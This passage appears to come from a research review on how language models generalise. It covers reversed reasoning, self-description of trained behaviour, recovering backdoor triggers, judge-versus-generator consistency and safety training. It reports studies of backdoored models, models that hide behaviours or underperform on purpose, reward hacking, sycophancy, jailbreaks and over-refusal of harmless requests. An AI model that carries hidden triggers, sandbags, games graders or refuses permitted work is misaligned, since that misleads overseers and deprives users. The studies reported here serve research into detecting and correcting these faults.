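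The researchers trained students on different combinations of the three tasks to find out which tasks mattered. Learning to write the backward question as well as the forward solution helped, and adding the backward solution helped further. Training only on solving backward questions gave the worst result, sometimes below the student's score before training. The researchers suggest that backward questions are too unlike the test questions for training on them alone to help.

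Writing the backward question may help for a reason unrelated to inversion. The backward version of the question about James says that he paid $110, which is the original answer, so a student that learns to write it from the original question also learns to produce that answer. This probably isn't the main reason, because one of the other baselines trained students to predict the answer separately and did hardly any better than ordinary distillation.

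Chen and colleagues also tested transfer from forward training to backward questions, using a backward version of GSM8K written by GPT-4. The student scored 17.4% before training and 27.5% after ordinary distillation, which contained no backward questions. Training with a second solution per question gave 29.0%, and RevThink gave 32.1%. Most of the improvement on backward questions therefore came from forward training, though some of it may reflect a general improvement in writing out solutions.

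### Training on backward questions alone

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the closest match in quantity in *When Inverse Data Outperforms*. They started with s1k, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with long written solutions, and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 turn each question into a backward one and solve it. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on the forward set, the backward set or a mixture. The scores are averages over MATH, the AIME mathematics competition and GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

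| Training data | Examples | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 1,000 | 25.9% | 42.6% | 50.6% |
| Backward only | 1,000 | 27.5% | 46.6% | 57.4% |
| 500 of each | 1,000 | 24.5% | 40.3% | not tested |
| Both sets | 2,000 | 23.1% | 31.5% | 53.6% |

Training on backward questions alone gave a higher average score than training on forward ones at every model size. This is the strongest result in favour of training on the inverse task, but it has several weaknesses. AIME counts for a third of the average but has only 30 questions, so the 14B model's 13-point gain there amounts to four questions. Without AIME, the lead shrinks to about half a point for the smallest model and 4 points for the other two. Most of the remaining lead comes from the science questions. On MATH, the smallest model did slightly worse after backward training and the 7B model barely changed.

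The questions are also only loosely "backward". The prompt asked DeepSeek-R1 to turn the answer into a thought-provoking question and the question into an insightful answer. In one example, the forward question asks for whole numbers satisfying a³ + b⁴ + c⁵ = d¹¹, with a limit on their size. The backward question gives two solutions, (128, 32, 16, 4) and (160, 16, 8, 4), and asks for the exponents and the limit. Solving this requires finding a rule from examples, which is a different problem from recovering one hidden number. The forward and backward questions may also differ in difficulty and solution length, either of which could affect the result.

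This seems to contradict RevThink, where training on backward questions alone did worst. The most likely explanation is that the models learned different things in the two experiments. RevThink's students were trained and tested on the same kinds of question, so leaving out the forward ones removed their most relevant practice. Neither of Deng and colleagues' training sets closely matches the tests. Training on a thousand long solutions in either direction may mainly elicit a habit of careful reasoning, and this set of backward questions may have done that better.

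Deng and colleagues think mixing forward and inverse questions gives the model conflicting signals. After training on both, their models distinguished less clearly between the right response to a question and the response to its inverse. But mixing helped in MetaMath and RevThink, and the 14B model in this study also did better on the mixture than on forward questions alone. The 7B model's score on MATH fell from 77.0% to 56.0% with mixed data, but the drop is so large that something may have gone wrong in training.

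### Teaching a model when to work backwards

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, taught models to choose between forward and backward reasoning. They identified 171 problems in GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH) and AIME that are easier to solve by starting from the goal.

The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to write three kinds of backward question for their training set. One swaps the answer with a given condition, as in the beef example. Another gives an intermediate result and asks what must have been true to reach it. The third presents a faulty solution and asks for the error. The researchers fine-tuned four models on easy examples and then on hard ones, keeping some forward solutions in the mixture so that the models could still reason forward. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, shorter correct solutions and a suitable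 choice of direction.

The table separates the average over the three ordinary test sets from the score on 300 new backward questions.

| Model | Ordinary: before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Backward: before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 61.0% | 64.6% | 67.3% | 75.3% | 79.0% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.7% | 70.7% | 71.7% | 79.3% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
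| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 79.7% | 82.4% | 88.3% | 89.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 85.6% | 84.0% | 86.2% | 90.3% | 91.7% | 93.0% |

Fine-tuning improved all four models on backward questions, but it improved only the weakest one on ordinary questions. The two largest got slightly worse on ordinary questions, mostly on AIME. Reinforcement learning more than reversed these losses, but it also used ordinary maths problems and rewarded shorter answers. Shorter answers alone can raise scores in this test, because the researchers cut off answers at about 16,000 tokens and the original Qwen3 models averaged over 12,000 on AIME. The researchers did not train a comparison model on the same amount of forward data.

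The 14B model gained only about five correct answers on the 171 problems that suit backward reasoning. But it learned to vary its approach, working backwards on 12% of GSM8K problems, 30% of MATH-500 problems and 79% of the new backward questions.

### Do backward questions teach checking?

Chen and colleagues motivate RevThink with the idea that backward questions might help ordinary reasoning by teaching a model to check its answers. If Emma has two apples and Jack has three, and a student wrongly totals them as six, working backwards from six gives Jack four apples, which contradicts the three in the question.

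Checking an answer to a backward question can be easier than finding one. Deb and colleagues put a number back into each backward question and asked GPT-3.5 whether the known answer then followed. It accepted 76% of the correct numbers and rejected 93% of the wrong ones, though the wrong numbers were at least twice as large as the correct ones, so many were probably easy to spot. A model that can check this well can propose a number and test it, much as Chaudhry and colleagues' model proposed celebrities and tested them.

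More direct evidence comes from a different team, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning, rewarding one version for solving maths problems and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right. Both trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size. The first two columns of scores are averages over six maths tests, and the last three show how often each model correctly judged another model's solutions.

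| Model | Solving: trained to solve | Solving: trained to judge | Judging: before | Judging: trained to solve | Judging: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to judge improved their solving about as much as training them to solve did. The researchers conclude that learning to solve doesn't teach models to judge. That fits the results for the two smaller models, but the 7B model's judging improved almost as much from training to solve as from training to judge.

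They also asked the models to continue partly written solutions containing deliberate mistakes. The models trained to judge recovered from the mistakes far more often, whereas training to solve barely helped. We would expect this if practice at checking carries over to ordinary reasoning.

Judging a solution differs from answering a backward question, though, because the model sees the original problem. An obvious way to judge an answer is to solve the problem again, so training to judge may include a lot of forward practice. Training to judge also didn't have to help much to be about as good as training to solve. With a majority vote among its answers, the 1.5B model scored 52.2% on MATH-500 before training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge.

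Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, found much less transfer from checking answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of good and bad responses to make the good ones more likely. They trained one version on solutions to GSM8K problems and another on verdicts about whether an answer was right. Training on solutions raised accuracy from 83.1% to 86.6%, while training on verdicts raised it only to 83.6%.

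Training on verdicts may not have taught the model to check answers, which would weaken the paper's conclusion that solving and checking are separate skills. After this training, the model rejected fewer correct answers (4.3% instead of 13.4%) but also caught fewer of its own mistakes (46.3% instead of 67.8%), so the main change was that it approved answers more often. The test used only 250 to 350 problems per model, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 2 points, and even the gain from training on solutions could be due to chance.

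Among the studies that trained on backward questions, Liu and colleagues' study comes closest to testing whether models got better at catching mistakes. A third of their 300 new backward questions involve finding the error in a faulty solution, but they report only a combined score for all three kinds of question. They also trained their models to find errors, so even a separate score wouldn't show whether training on backward reasoning improves that skill. RevThink's student models had no such training, so giving them partly written solutions with deliberate mistakes would be a more direct test.

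## From trained behaviour to describing or judging it, and back

A behaviour and a description or judgement of it are less closely paired than a maths problem and its backward version, which each have an answer that a program can check. A model trained to take risks may be unable to describe itself as risk-taking, and a model that correctly classifies a request as harmful may comply with it anyway. Transfer from behaviour to description would be useful to developers, because asking a model how it behaves takes much less work than testing it in every situation.

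### Describing a behaviour after learning it

Betley, Bao and colleagues (*Tell me about yourself*, 2025) fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behaviour without naming it, and found that the models could often describe the behaviour afterwards. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on insecure code and could then state "The code I write is insecure".

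Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these tests with open models:

- Gemma-2-9B learned to choose gambles over smaller but certain rewards. The test asked, for example, whether it preferred risk or safety.
- Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B learned to write code with security flaws. The test asked whether its code was secure.
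- Gemma-2-27B learned to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". The test asked it to pick the word from a list or define it, among other things.

The table shows how often the models described their behaviour correctly. The last column is for a much smaller kind of fine-tuning, which helps explain the result.

| Trained behaviour | Fine-tuning in every layer | Smallest fine-tuning, in one layer |
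|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 82% | 85% |
| Secret word "ring" | 72% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 68% | 56% |

Several of the questions have only two possible answers, so a guess would often be right. A better comparison is a test in which Bozoukov and colleagues asked a model about one behaviour after giving it the change learned for another. Only 18% to 22% of its answers described insecure code when it had the change for risky choices, and about 10% described a taste for risk when it had the change for insecure code.

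Both columns of the table use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In its smallest form, the addition to a layer's output for an input x is v(u·x), where u and v are learned vectors. Since u·x is a single number, the input affects only how far the output moves along v. Fine-tuning with this smallest form nearly matched the larger kind of fine-tuning.

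Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that larger additions often work the same way. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices, and the addition moved the model's internal state along nearly the same line whatever the model was reading, even an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For a model trained to play safe, the words closest to this direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Training a single vector directly also produced the self-description.

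The toy model of a weight update shows why this differs from learning a fact. There, a training step on a → b changed only the column for a, because the update contained the factor e_aᵀ. Now suppose the model also has a vector v that it adds to the scores for every input. The same training step changes v by

Δv = η(e_b − p)

This formula has no factor for the input, so the step also raises b's score after inputs the model has never trained on.

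A behaviour can therefore transfer to self-description without the model reversing anything. The same push towards risk makes a gamble more likely in one prompt and the word "risk" more likely in another. This may or may not be self-awareness, since choosing "risk" over "safety" might just be another risky choice. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, so there is no sign of a shared mechanism for self-description.

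The same explanation may apply to a broader behaviour. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that make a model broadly harmful, then on data that undo the harm. The harmful versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original and repaired versions rated themselves.

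### Open questions and ordinary models

Models are much worse at describing their trained behaviour when the question contains no hint of it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, training each to show its own behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or adding mistakes only when asked to fix spelling. They then asked the copies general questions, for example whether they had any unusual characteristics. Copies of Qwen3 described their behaviour less than 10% of the time, and a model with 14 billion parameters did no better than one with 0.6 billion.

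The researchers next trained a single LoRA adapter, shared by all the copies, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. On behaviours left out of this training, the adapter raised the share of correct descriptions to 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest.

Training models to describe some behaviours helped them describe others, but training them to reverse some facts usually didn't help them reverse others. One likely reason is that a trained behaviour affects the model's internal state in many contexts, so the shared addition has something to detect. A question about Daphne Barrington's film doesn't activate her name in the same way.

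The method also worked on 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide a behaviour and deny it. An automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the shared addition and 53% with the next-best tool. But the addition also produces false reports. When it was applied to two models that underperform on purpose, 33.0% of answers described this kind of behaviour, but so did 15.8% of answers from models with other faults.

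Without narrow training of this sort, models seem to know little about themselves in particular. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, had 12 models predict their own behaviour on nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. They then calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measured behaviour:

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
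|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | 0.35 |

The last two rows also use the exact test questions. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models mostly describe AI assistants in general. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answer more flattering.

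Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training changed that behaviour too, so the predictions partly described the models as they used to be. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations is hard for a model to report because, unlike a constant push towards risk, it isn't represented anywhere while the model answers a single question.

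### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite direction, from description to behaviour, in *Taken out of context*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training data contained no examples of these behaviours. The model then had to answer questions as each chatbot, without writing out any reasoning.

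| Training data | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 300 copies of each description | at most 6% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description | 17% |

The researchers attribute the difference between 2% and 6% to errors in the automatic scoring. Examples of other chatbots performing their tasks helped only when the descriptions were also paraphrased. Paraphrases also improved forward recall of the invented biographies.

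Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions, but acting on them was harder. It was harder still when the prompt identified a chatbot only by its maker, because the model had to combine two facts, for example that a company made Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best score in this setting was 9%.

This isn't a strict reversal either, because the prompt usually names the chatbot. The model can go from the name to the description and then do something it already knew how to do, such as write German. The invented instructions in *The Reversal Curse* worked in a similar way, but only when the question came before the answer.

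A weak tendency learned from descriptions can still matter if later training rewards it. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues gave Llama-7B up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 extra points for writing it in German, though the prompt never mentioned German. A model already trained on descriptions of Pangolin wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 steps of this training. A control model, trained on the same data without those descriptions, never discovered the extra reward.

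Training on documents about behaviour can also have side effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) trains a model on documents that associate two behaviours with the same character. Fine-tuning the model on one behaviour can then bring out the other, even if it is harmful and the new training data contain no examples of it.

### Naming a hidden condition

Some models have a backdoor, which makes them misbehave only under a hidden condition, such as a code word in the request. Testers who don't know the condition may never see the misbehaviour, so it would help if the model could name the condition.

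This pair is much closer to a reversed fact. The model learns to go from the condition to the misbehaviour, but answering the question requires going from the misbehaviour to the condition. Betley and colleagues found that models usually fail at this, which they attributed to the reversal curse. They had more success with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o after adding reversed training pairs, in which the model sees a response and has to produce the request that led to it.

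In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried reversed pairs on two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They scored each guess by its overlap with the true condition, dividing what the two share by everything in either. For example, if the condition were "green paper kite", the guess "green kite" would score 2/3.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored 0 even when the researchers took the best of 200 guesses. Reversed pairs raised the scores to only 0.02 and 0.042. Shen and colleagues suggest that small models lack the necessary reasoning ability, and that the backdoors in this study were more complex than those in the earlier work.

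A difference between the tests may also have contributed. Betley and colleagues showed the model a bad response, had it write a request, and checked whether that request contained the condition. This task closely matches the reversed training pairs. Shen and colleagues gave the model an ordinary request, without a bad response, and asked it to name the condition. Their models may have learned the reversed pairs without being able to use them in this format.

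Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a condition, a program adds the proposal to ten requests, and a frozen copy of the model answers them. If E is the share of answers that show the misbehaviour and L is a score between 0 and 1 for how short the proposal is, the reward is

R = (E + E × L) / 2

A proposal that works 80% of the time earns 0.8 if L is 1, and 0.6 if L is 0.5. A short proposal that never works earns nothing. Because successes are rare at first, the researchers store promising proposals and reuse them in later training steps.

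Across five kinds of backdoor, the overlap for the best of five guesses was at most 0.008 before this stage and between 0.54 and 1.00 after it. The lowest score came from a model that had found a shorter version of the condition that also worked. In four of the five cases, the rewards stayed near zero for a period and then rose suddenly.

The recovered conditions were useful for defence. One model misbehaved 79.4% of the time when its condition was present. Retraining it to respond safely to the proposals found by reinforcement learning reduced this rate to 4.7%. Using only the proposals from reversed pairs reduced it to 71.5%.

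It is less clear that the models had become aware of their own backdoors. During training, the frozen copy's answers showed which proposals worked, so the model could have found the condition by trial and error and then learned to repeat it, much as a model can search for an invented celebrity by proposing names and checking each one. But the reversed pairs may have made the model likely enough to propose the right condition, in which case reinforcement learning elicited something the model had stored. A useful control would be a model given the same task and rewards but never trained on the backdoor. If it found the condition just as quickly, the method would be a good search procedure, but its success would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

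A result from Shenoy and colleagues suggests why it is hard to name the condition that triggers a trained behaviour. They tested models trained to comply with harmful requests written in code. Their method detected the unsafe compliance in seven of nine models, but its output never mentioned the code. They point out that the names of the codes appeared only in users' messages, which the models were not trained to produce. The same training signal is missing in fact reversal.

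Wang and colleagues got Gemma 3 12B to take risks only under a hidden condition by adding the same vector whether or not the condition was present. Their preliminary explanation is that the vector makes the model respond to a signal that the condition already produced. If so, a further problem is that the change to the model may contain little information about the condition. The model also failed when asked whether it had a backdoor, which is an easier question than what the condition was.

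### Producing an answer and judging it

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) uses this example to introduce generator-validator consistency, meaning that a model's judgement of its own answer agrees with what it was asked to produce.

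A model could pass a simple version of this test by approving everything. For some tasks, the researchers randomly ask it for a right or a wrong answer, then check whether its later judgement of that answer matches the request. For others, it has to pick its own answer from two options shown in random order. Guessing scores 50% on both kinds of task. GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time and Alpaca-30B, an early open model, 59.9%.

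To improve consistency, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues had Alpaca-30B answer questions and judge its answers, kept only the consistent pairs, and fine-tuned the model on both halves of each pair. They repeated this for three rounds without any human labels. Average consistency over six tasks rose from 65.1% to 94.1%. (The starting score is higher here because the model reasoned step by step on the arithmetic tasks.)

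In one task, the model must give a harmless reply to a harmful question and judge whether a reply is harmful. GPT-4 graded the replies.

| Training | Consistency | Judging | Replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| All of its own examples | 53.5% | 91.4% | 75.2% |
| Consistent examples, one round | 79.7% | 96.2% | 86.6% |
| Consistent examples, three rounds | 82.8% | 96.7% | 83.7% |

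The second row shows that training on the model's own output isn't enough, and that its judging can improve without its replies getting better. Consistency also improved on categories of harmful question that the training data didn't cover. But the models trained on replies and judgements together, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on one improves the other. Agreement between the two can also filter for correct answers, which would improve both without transfer.

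Later work treats consistency as a matter of degree. *RankAlign* (2025) compares the scores a model gives to many possible answers when producing them with the scores it gives when judging them. Its training method reduces the gap by 31.8% on average. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) warns that forcing the two sets of scores together can suppress correct answers. A correct answer may be unlikely simply because there are more common ways to put it.

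A model that gives better answers isn't always a better judge, either. In *UQ* (2025), a test built from unsolved questions, OpenAI's o3 was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at judging answers but not at producing them.

A model can be much better at recognising harmful requests than at resisting them. Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, gave models 500 disguised harmful requests. Qwen2.5-72B recognised all of them as harmful when asked to judge them, but resisted only 21% when asked to respond.

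This resembles the reversal curse only in that a model succeeds at one task and fails at the paired one. Here, both prompts contain the harmful request, so the model doesn't have to recall the request from the response. The tasks differ, and recognising harm in one doesn't make the model act on that recognition in the other.

Ding and colleagues used a model's judgements to reward its responses. The model earned 1 point for judging a request harmful and responding safely, and lost 1 point for judging it harmful but giving a harmful response. On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of disguised requests that succeeded fell from 81% to 0%. This makes good use of the model's ability to judge, but the training directly rewarded safe responses, so the improvement isn't transfer from judging alone.

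They also report that fine-tuning the resulting model on a few examples of judging made its responses even safer. This comes closer to showing transfer, but only in a model whose earlier training had already linked its responses to its judgements.

A cleaner test would train a model only to recognise a fault and then measure how often it commits that fault. The closest examples are the experiments that trained models only to judge maths solutions, which had mixed effects on solving. Chen and colleagues also found that their 7B model trained to judge used about a quarter as much text to solve a problem as the version trained to solve. When they alternated between the two kinds of training, models of all three sizes scored 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than with training to solve alone.

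Comparable tests for faults such as flattery or deception seem to be scarce, and the results from mathematics may not carry over to them. Training in mathematics rewards right answers, which encourages a model to correct any wrong step it spots while solving a problem. But a model that can recognise flattery may still flatter if training on users' approval has rewarded it. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model to identify flattery in other models' replies and another to identify something irrelevant, such as the passive voice, then compare how often the two copies flatter users.

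## Safety training when the request is reworded

Responding to a paraphrased request requires a different kind of generalisation from an inverse task, because the model only has to recognise that the new wording calls for the same response. This is harder in safety training than in recalling facts, because a small change in wording can also make a harmful request harmless, and then the response should change.

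Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that rewording a harmful request in the past tense often got leading models to answer it. When they added past-tense examples to one model's training data, it refused these requests again, but it also refused harmless requests more often.

Results on newer models are more reassuring, though they concern changes of framing. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that one change of framing didn't significantly raise compliance with benchmark requests that the models had refused. According to *Introspective Coupling* (2026), safety training makes refusals highly stable across system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) that describe different role-play scenarios. Neither paper repeated the 2024 test, so they don't show whether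 the original gap has closed.

### Refusals that spread too far

Refusals can also generalise too widely. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained to refuse a harmful request also learns to associate the harmless parts of that request with refusal. In a request for help with a fake testimonial video, these parts include the words "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video.

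To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless version at three levels. Level 1 changed the words but kept every object and action, Level 2 could drop one object or action, and Level 3 could drop several. At Level 3, the filing cabinet request became a general question about safely obtaining documents from an office.

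The training loss was α times the loss on refusing harmful requests plus (1 − α) times the loss on answering harmless ones. The table shows how often an uncensored version of Llama-3 8B refused the harmless requests.

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
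| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With α = 1, the model trains only on refusals and can fit its data by refusing everything, so the last column is more informative. In that column, rewording a request hardly changes the refusal rate, but removing much of its content clearly lowers it. The model had learned to refuse based on the subject of the request as well as the harm in it.

The usual remedy is to add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with just 248 harmless versions of the harmful training requests:

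| Harmless training data | Everyday requests refused | Harmless but alarming requests refused | Maths problems refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5.0% | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| General instructions | 57.2% | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| Matched harmless versions | 21.1% | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

The matched versions worked much better, though the model was slightly less safe. But they have to match closely. When the researchers trained on Level 2 rewordings instead, the model refused 54.6% of everyday requests, almost as many as with the general instructions. Xue and colleagues write that their method makes the model refuse less often than the original, but their figures show this in only two of 20 comparisons.

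Similarity to the harmful requests can't be the whole explanation either. The model trained with general instructions refused nearly all the grade-school maths problems, which have little in common with requests about burglary or fraud.

### Training on reasons instead of refusals

The wording of the response also matters. Responses in safety datasets typically open with a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and then give a reason. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the statement from the reason. They fine-tuned four models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful requests. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests from two harmful test sets and from two sets of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

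| Response to harmful requests in training | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Statement only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason in general terms | 3% and 2% | 66% and 60% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

The model trained on both parts even refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Dropping the statement made the model much more helpful and only slightly more likely to comply with harmful requests. Reasons helped most when they included the action and what was wrong with it.

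When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, compliance with harmless requests fell to 44% and 46%, so the word "sorry" isn't the main problem. Using 15 different refusal statements instead of one raised compliance to 55% on both sets. A fixed opening presumably lets the model sort requests into two kinds with the first word of its response, before writing anything about the particular request, and a single alarming word in the request may decide which kind it is.

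In another experiment that supports this, Kim and Kim attached the refusal statement only to training responses for requests that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo, fell from 88% to 72%. Compliance with the same requests stayed at 88% to 90% in models trained with a different word. Each score is based on 50 requests, but all five words they tried showed the same pattern, some of them weakly.

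### Consistency training

Developers can also train directly for the property that a paraphrase test measures. Consistency training teaches a model to respond alike to different versions of the same input. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write its loss as

L = E[d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))]

Here x is a request, and τ₁ and τ₂ are two ways of presenting it. The function f gives whatever the training compares, such as the model's output, and d measures the distance between the two results. E is the average over requests and presentations.

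This formula doesn't include a correct answer, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have a loss of zero. Researchers therefore usually use the original model's response to a plain prompt as a fixed target for the response when something is added to the prompt.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of this. One, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), works on the model's output. The model first answers a plain question, such as what 2 + 2 is. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to give the same answer when the user adds "I like answer A". The loss is −log p(y | altered prompt), where y is the model's own answer to the plain prompt.

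Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activity and ignores the answer. Its loss is the average, over layers l and token positions t, of

‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

where h is the trained model's activity at that layer and position, and h₀ is the original model's. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model unstable.

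BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, about equally. BCT worked much better against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. On one test set, it cut the share of successful jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over two sets, 5.7% of jailbreaks succeeded after BCT, compared with 38.1% after ACT.

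BCT also made the model more cautious. After BCT, the model answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% after ACT, though this test had fewer than 200 requests. We would expect some extra refusals, since every target response in the jailbreak training was a refusal. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in harmless examples would solve the problem. Xue and colleagues' results suggest that those examples would have to closely resemble the harmful ones.

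### Other parts of the network and other faults

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to two more components. AttCT matches how strongly each attention head attends to each token. MLPCT matches the activations inside the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Both reduced sycophancy more than BCT did.

BCT did better on faults that develop over a whole reply or conversation. Some Gemma models, for example, produce text resembling emotional distress after a user repeatedly rejects their answers. BCT nearly eliminated this, while all three internal methods made it worse. Matching the model's activity on the prompt does little to control what it writes afterwards.

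They also studied models that misbehave only when a particular system prompt is present. BCT used the answers each model gave without that prompt as training targets, which reduced the misbehaviour to nearly zero. It also reduced misbehaviour when the prompt was paraphrased or referred to indirectly.

Transfer from one fault to another was less predictable. The researchers trained Gemma-3-27B against one fault at a time and tested it on the others. Lower scores are better in every column.

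| Training | Sycophancy (original model = 1) | Successful jailbreaks | Frustration (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Against sycophancy, with MLPCT | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Against jailbreaks, with BCT | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| Against frustration, with BCT | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Training against frustration made jailbreaks far more successful. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. They see the drop in sycophancy after jailbreak training as evidence that the two faults share a common structure. But that training didn't reduce jailbreaks on this model, so the drop can't be a side effect of better jailbreak resistance.

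### When agreement makes a model worse

Sometimes no version of a prompt is plainer than the others. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) handle this by asking the same question in several formats and training the model towards the answer it gives most often. They measure agreement as the chance that the model gives the same answer in two randomly chosen formats. If it answers "yes" in seven out of ten formats and "no" in three, the agreement is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or 53%.

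On one test of whether a statement follows from a text, the method raised Qwen2.5-3B's agreement from 52% to 79% and its F1 score from 39 to 58. It also generally improved results on formats left out of training. However, on a test of word meanings where the original model did badly, the trained model was slightly more consistent but performed slightly worse, with agreement rising from 85% to 87% and F1 falling from 11.5 to 10.0.

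Africa and Mani argue that the same can happen to a model's values. They fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults, producing 108 faulty models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT, ACT, and methods that train the model on the answer it is most confident in or on its own revised drafts. The last two columns show the average percentage-point change in how often the fault appeared.

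| Fault | Runs in which the fault decreased, all methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is graded | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad harmfulness learned from narrow data | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

The effect of consistency training depended heavily on the fault. Sycophancy usually got worse, though BCT's increase was not statistically significant. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training reinforces whatever the model already does reliably. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed template of praise and agreement, while attempts to exploit the grading varied widely between replies.

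Africa and Mani reconcile this with Irpan and colleagues' results by pointing out that the models in that earlier work were not sycophantic on plain prompts. Irpan and colleagues had stated the same assumption, and kept only jailbreak examples in which the model refused the plain request. In Africa and Mani's faulty models, the target answers often already contained the fault. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit their own example well, because the plain prompt there only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no opinion for the model to agree with.

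Consistency training increased sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in faulty models built from the base versions of Llama-3.1. In faulty models built from the versions already trained as helpful assistants, it decreased sycophancy by an average of 0.2 points.

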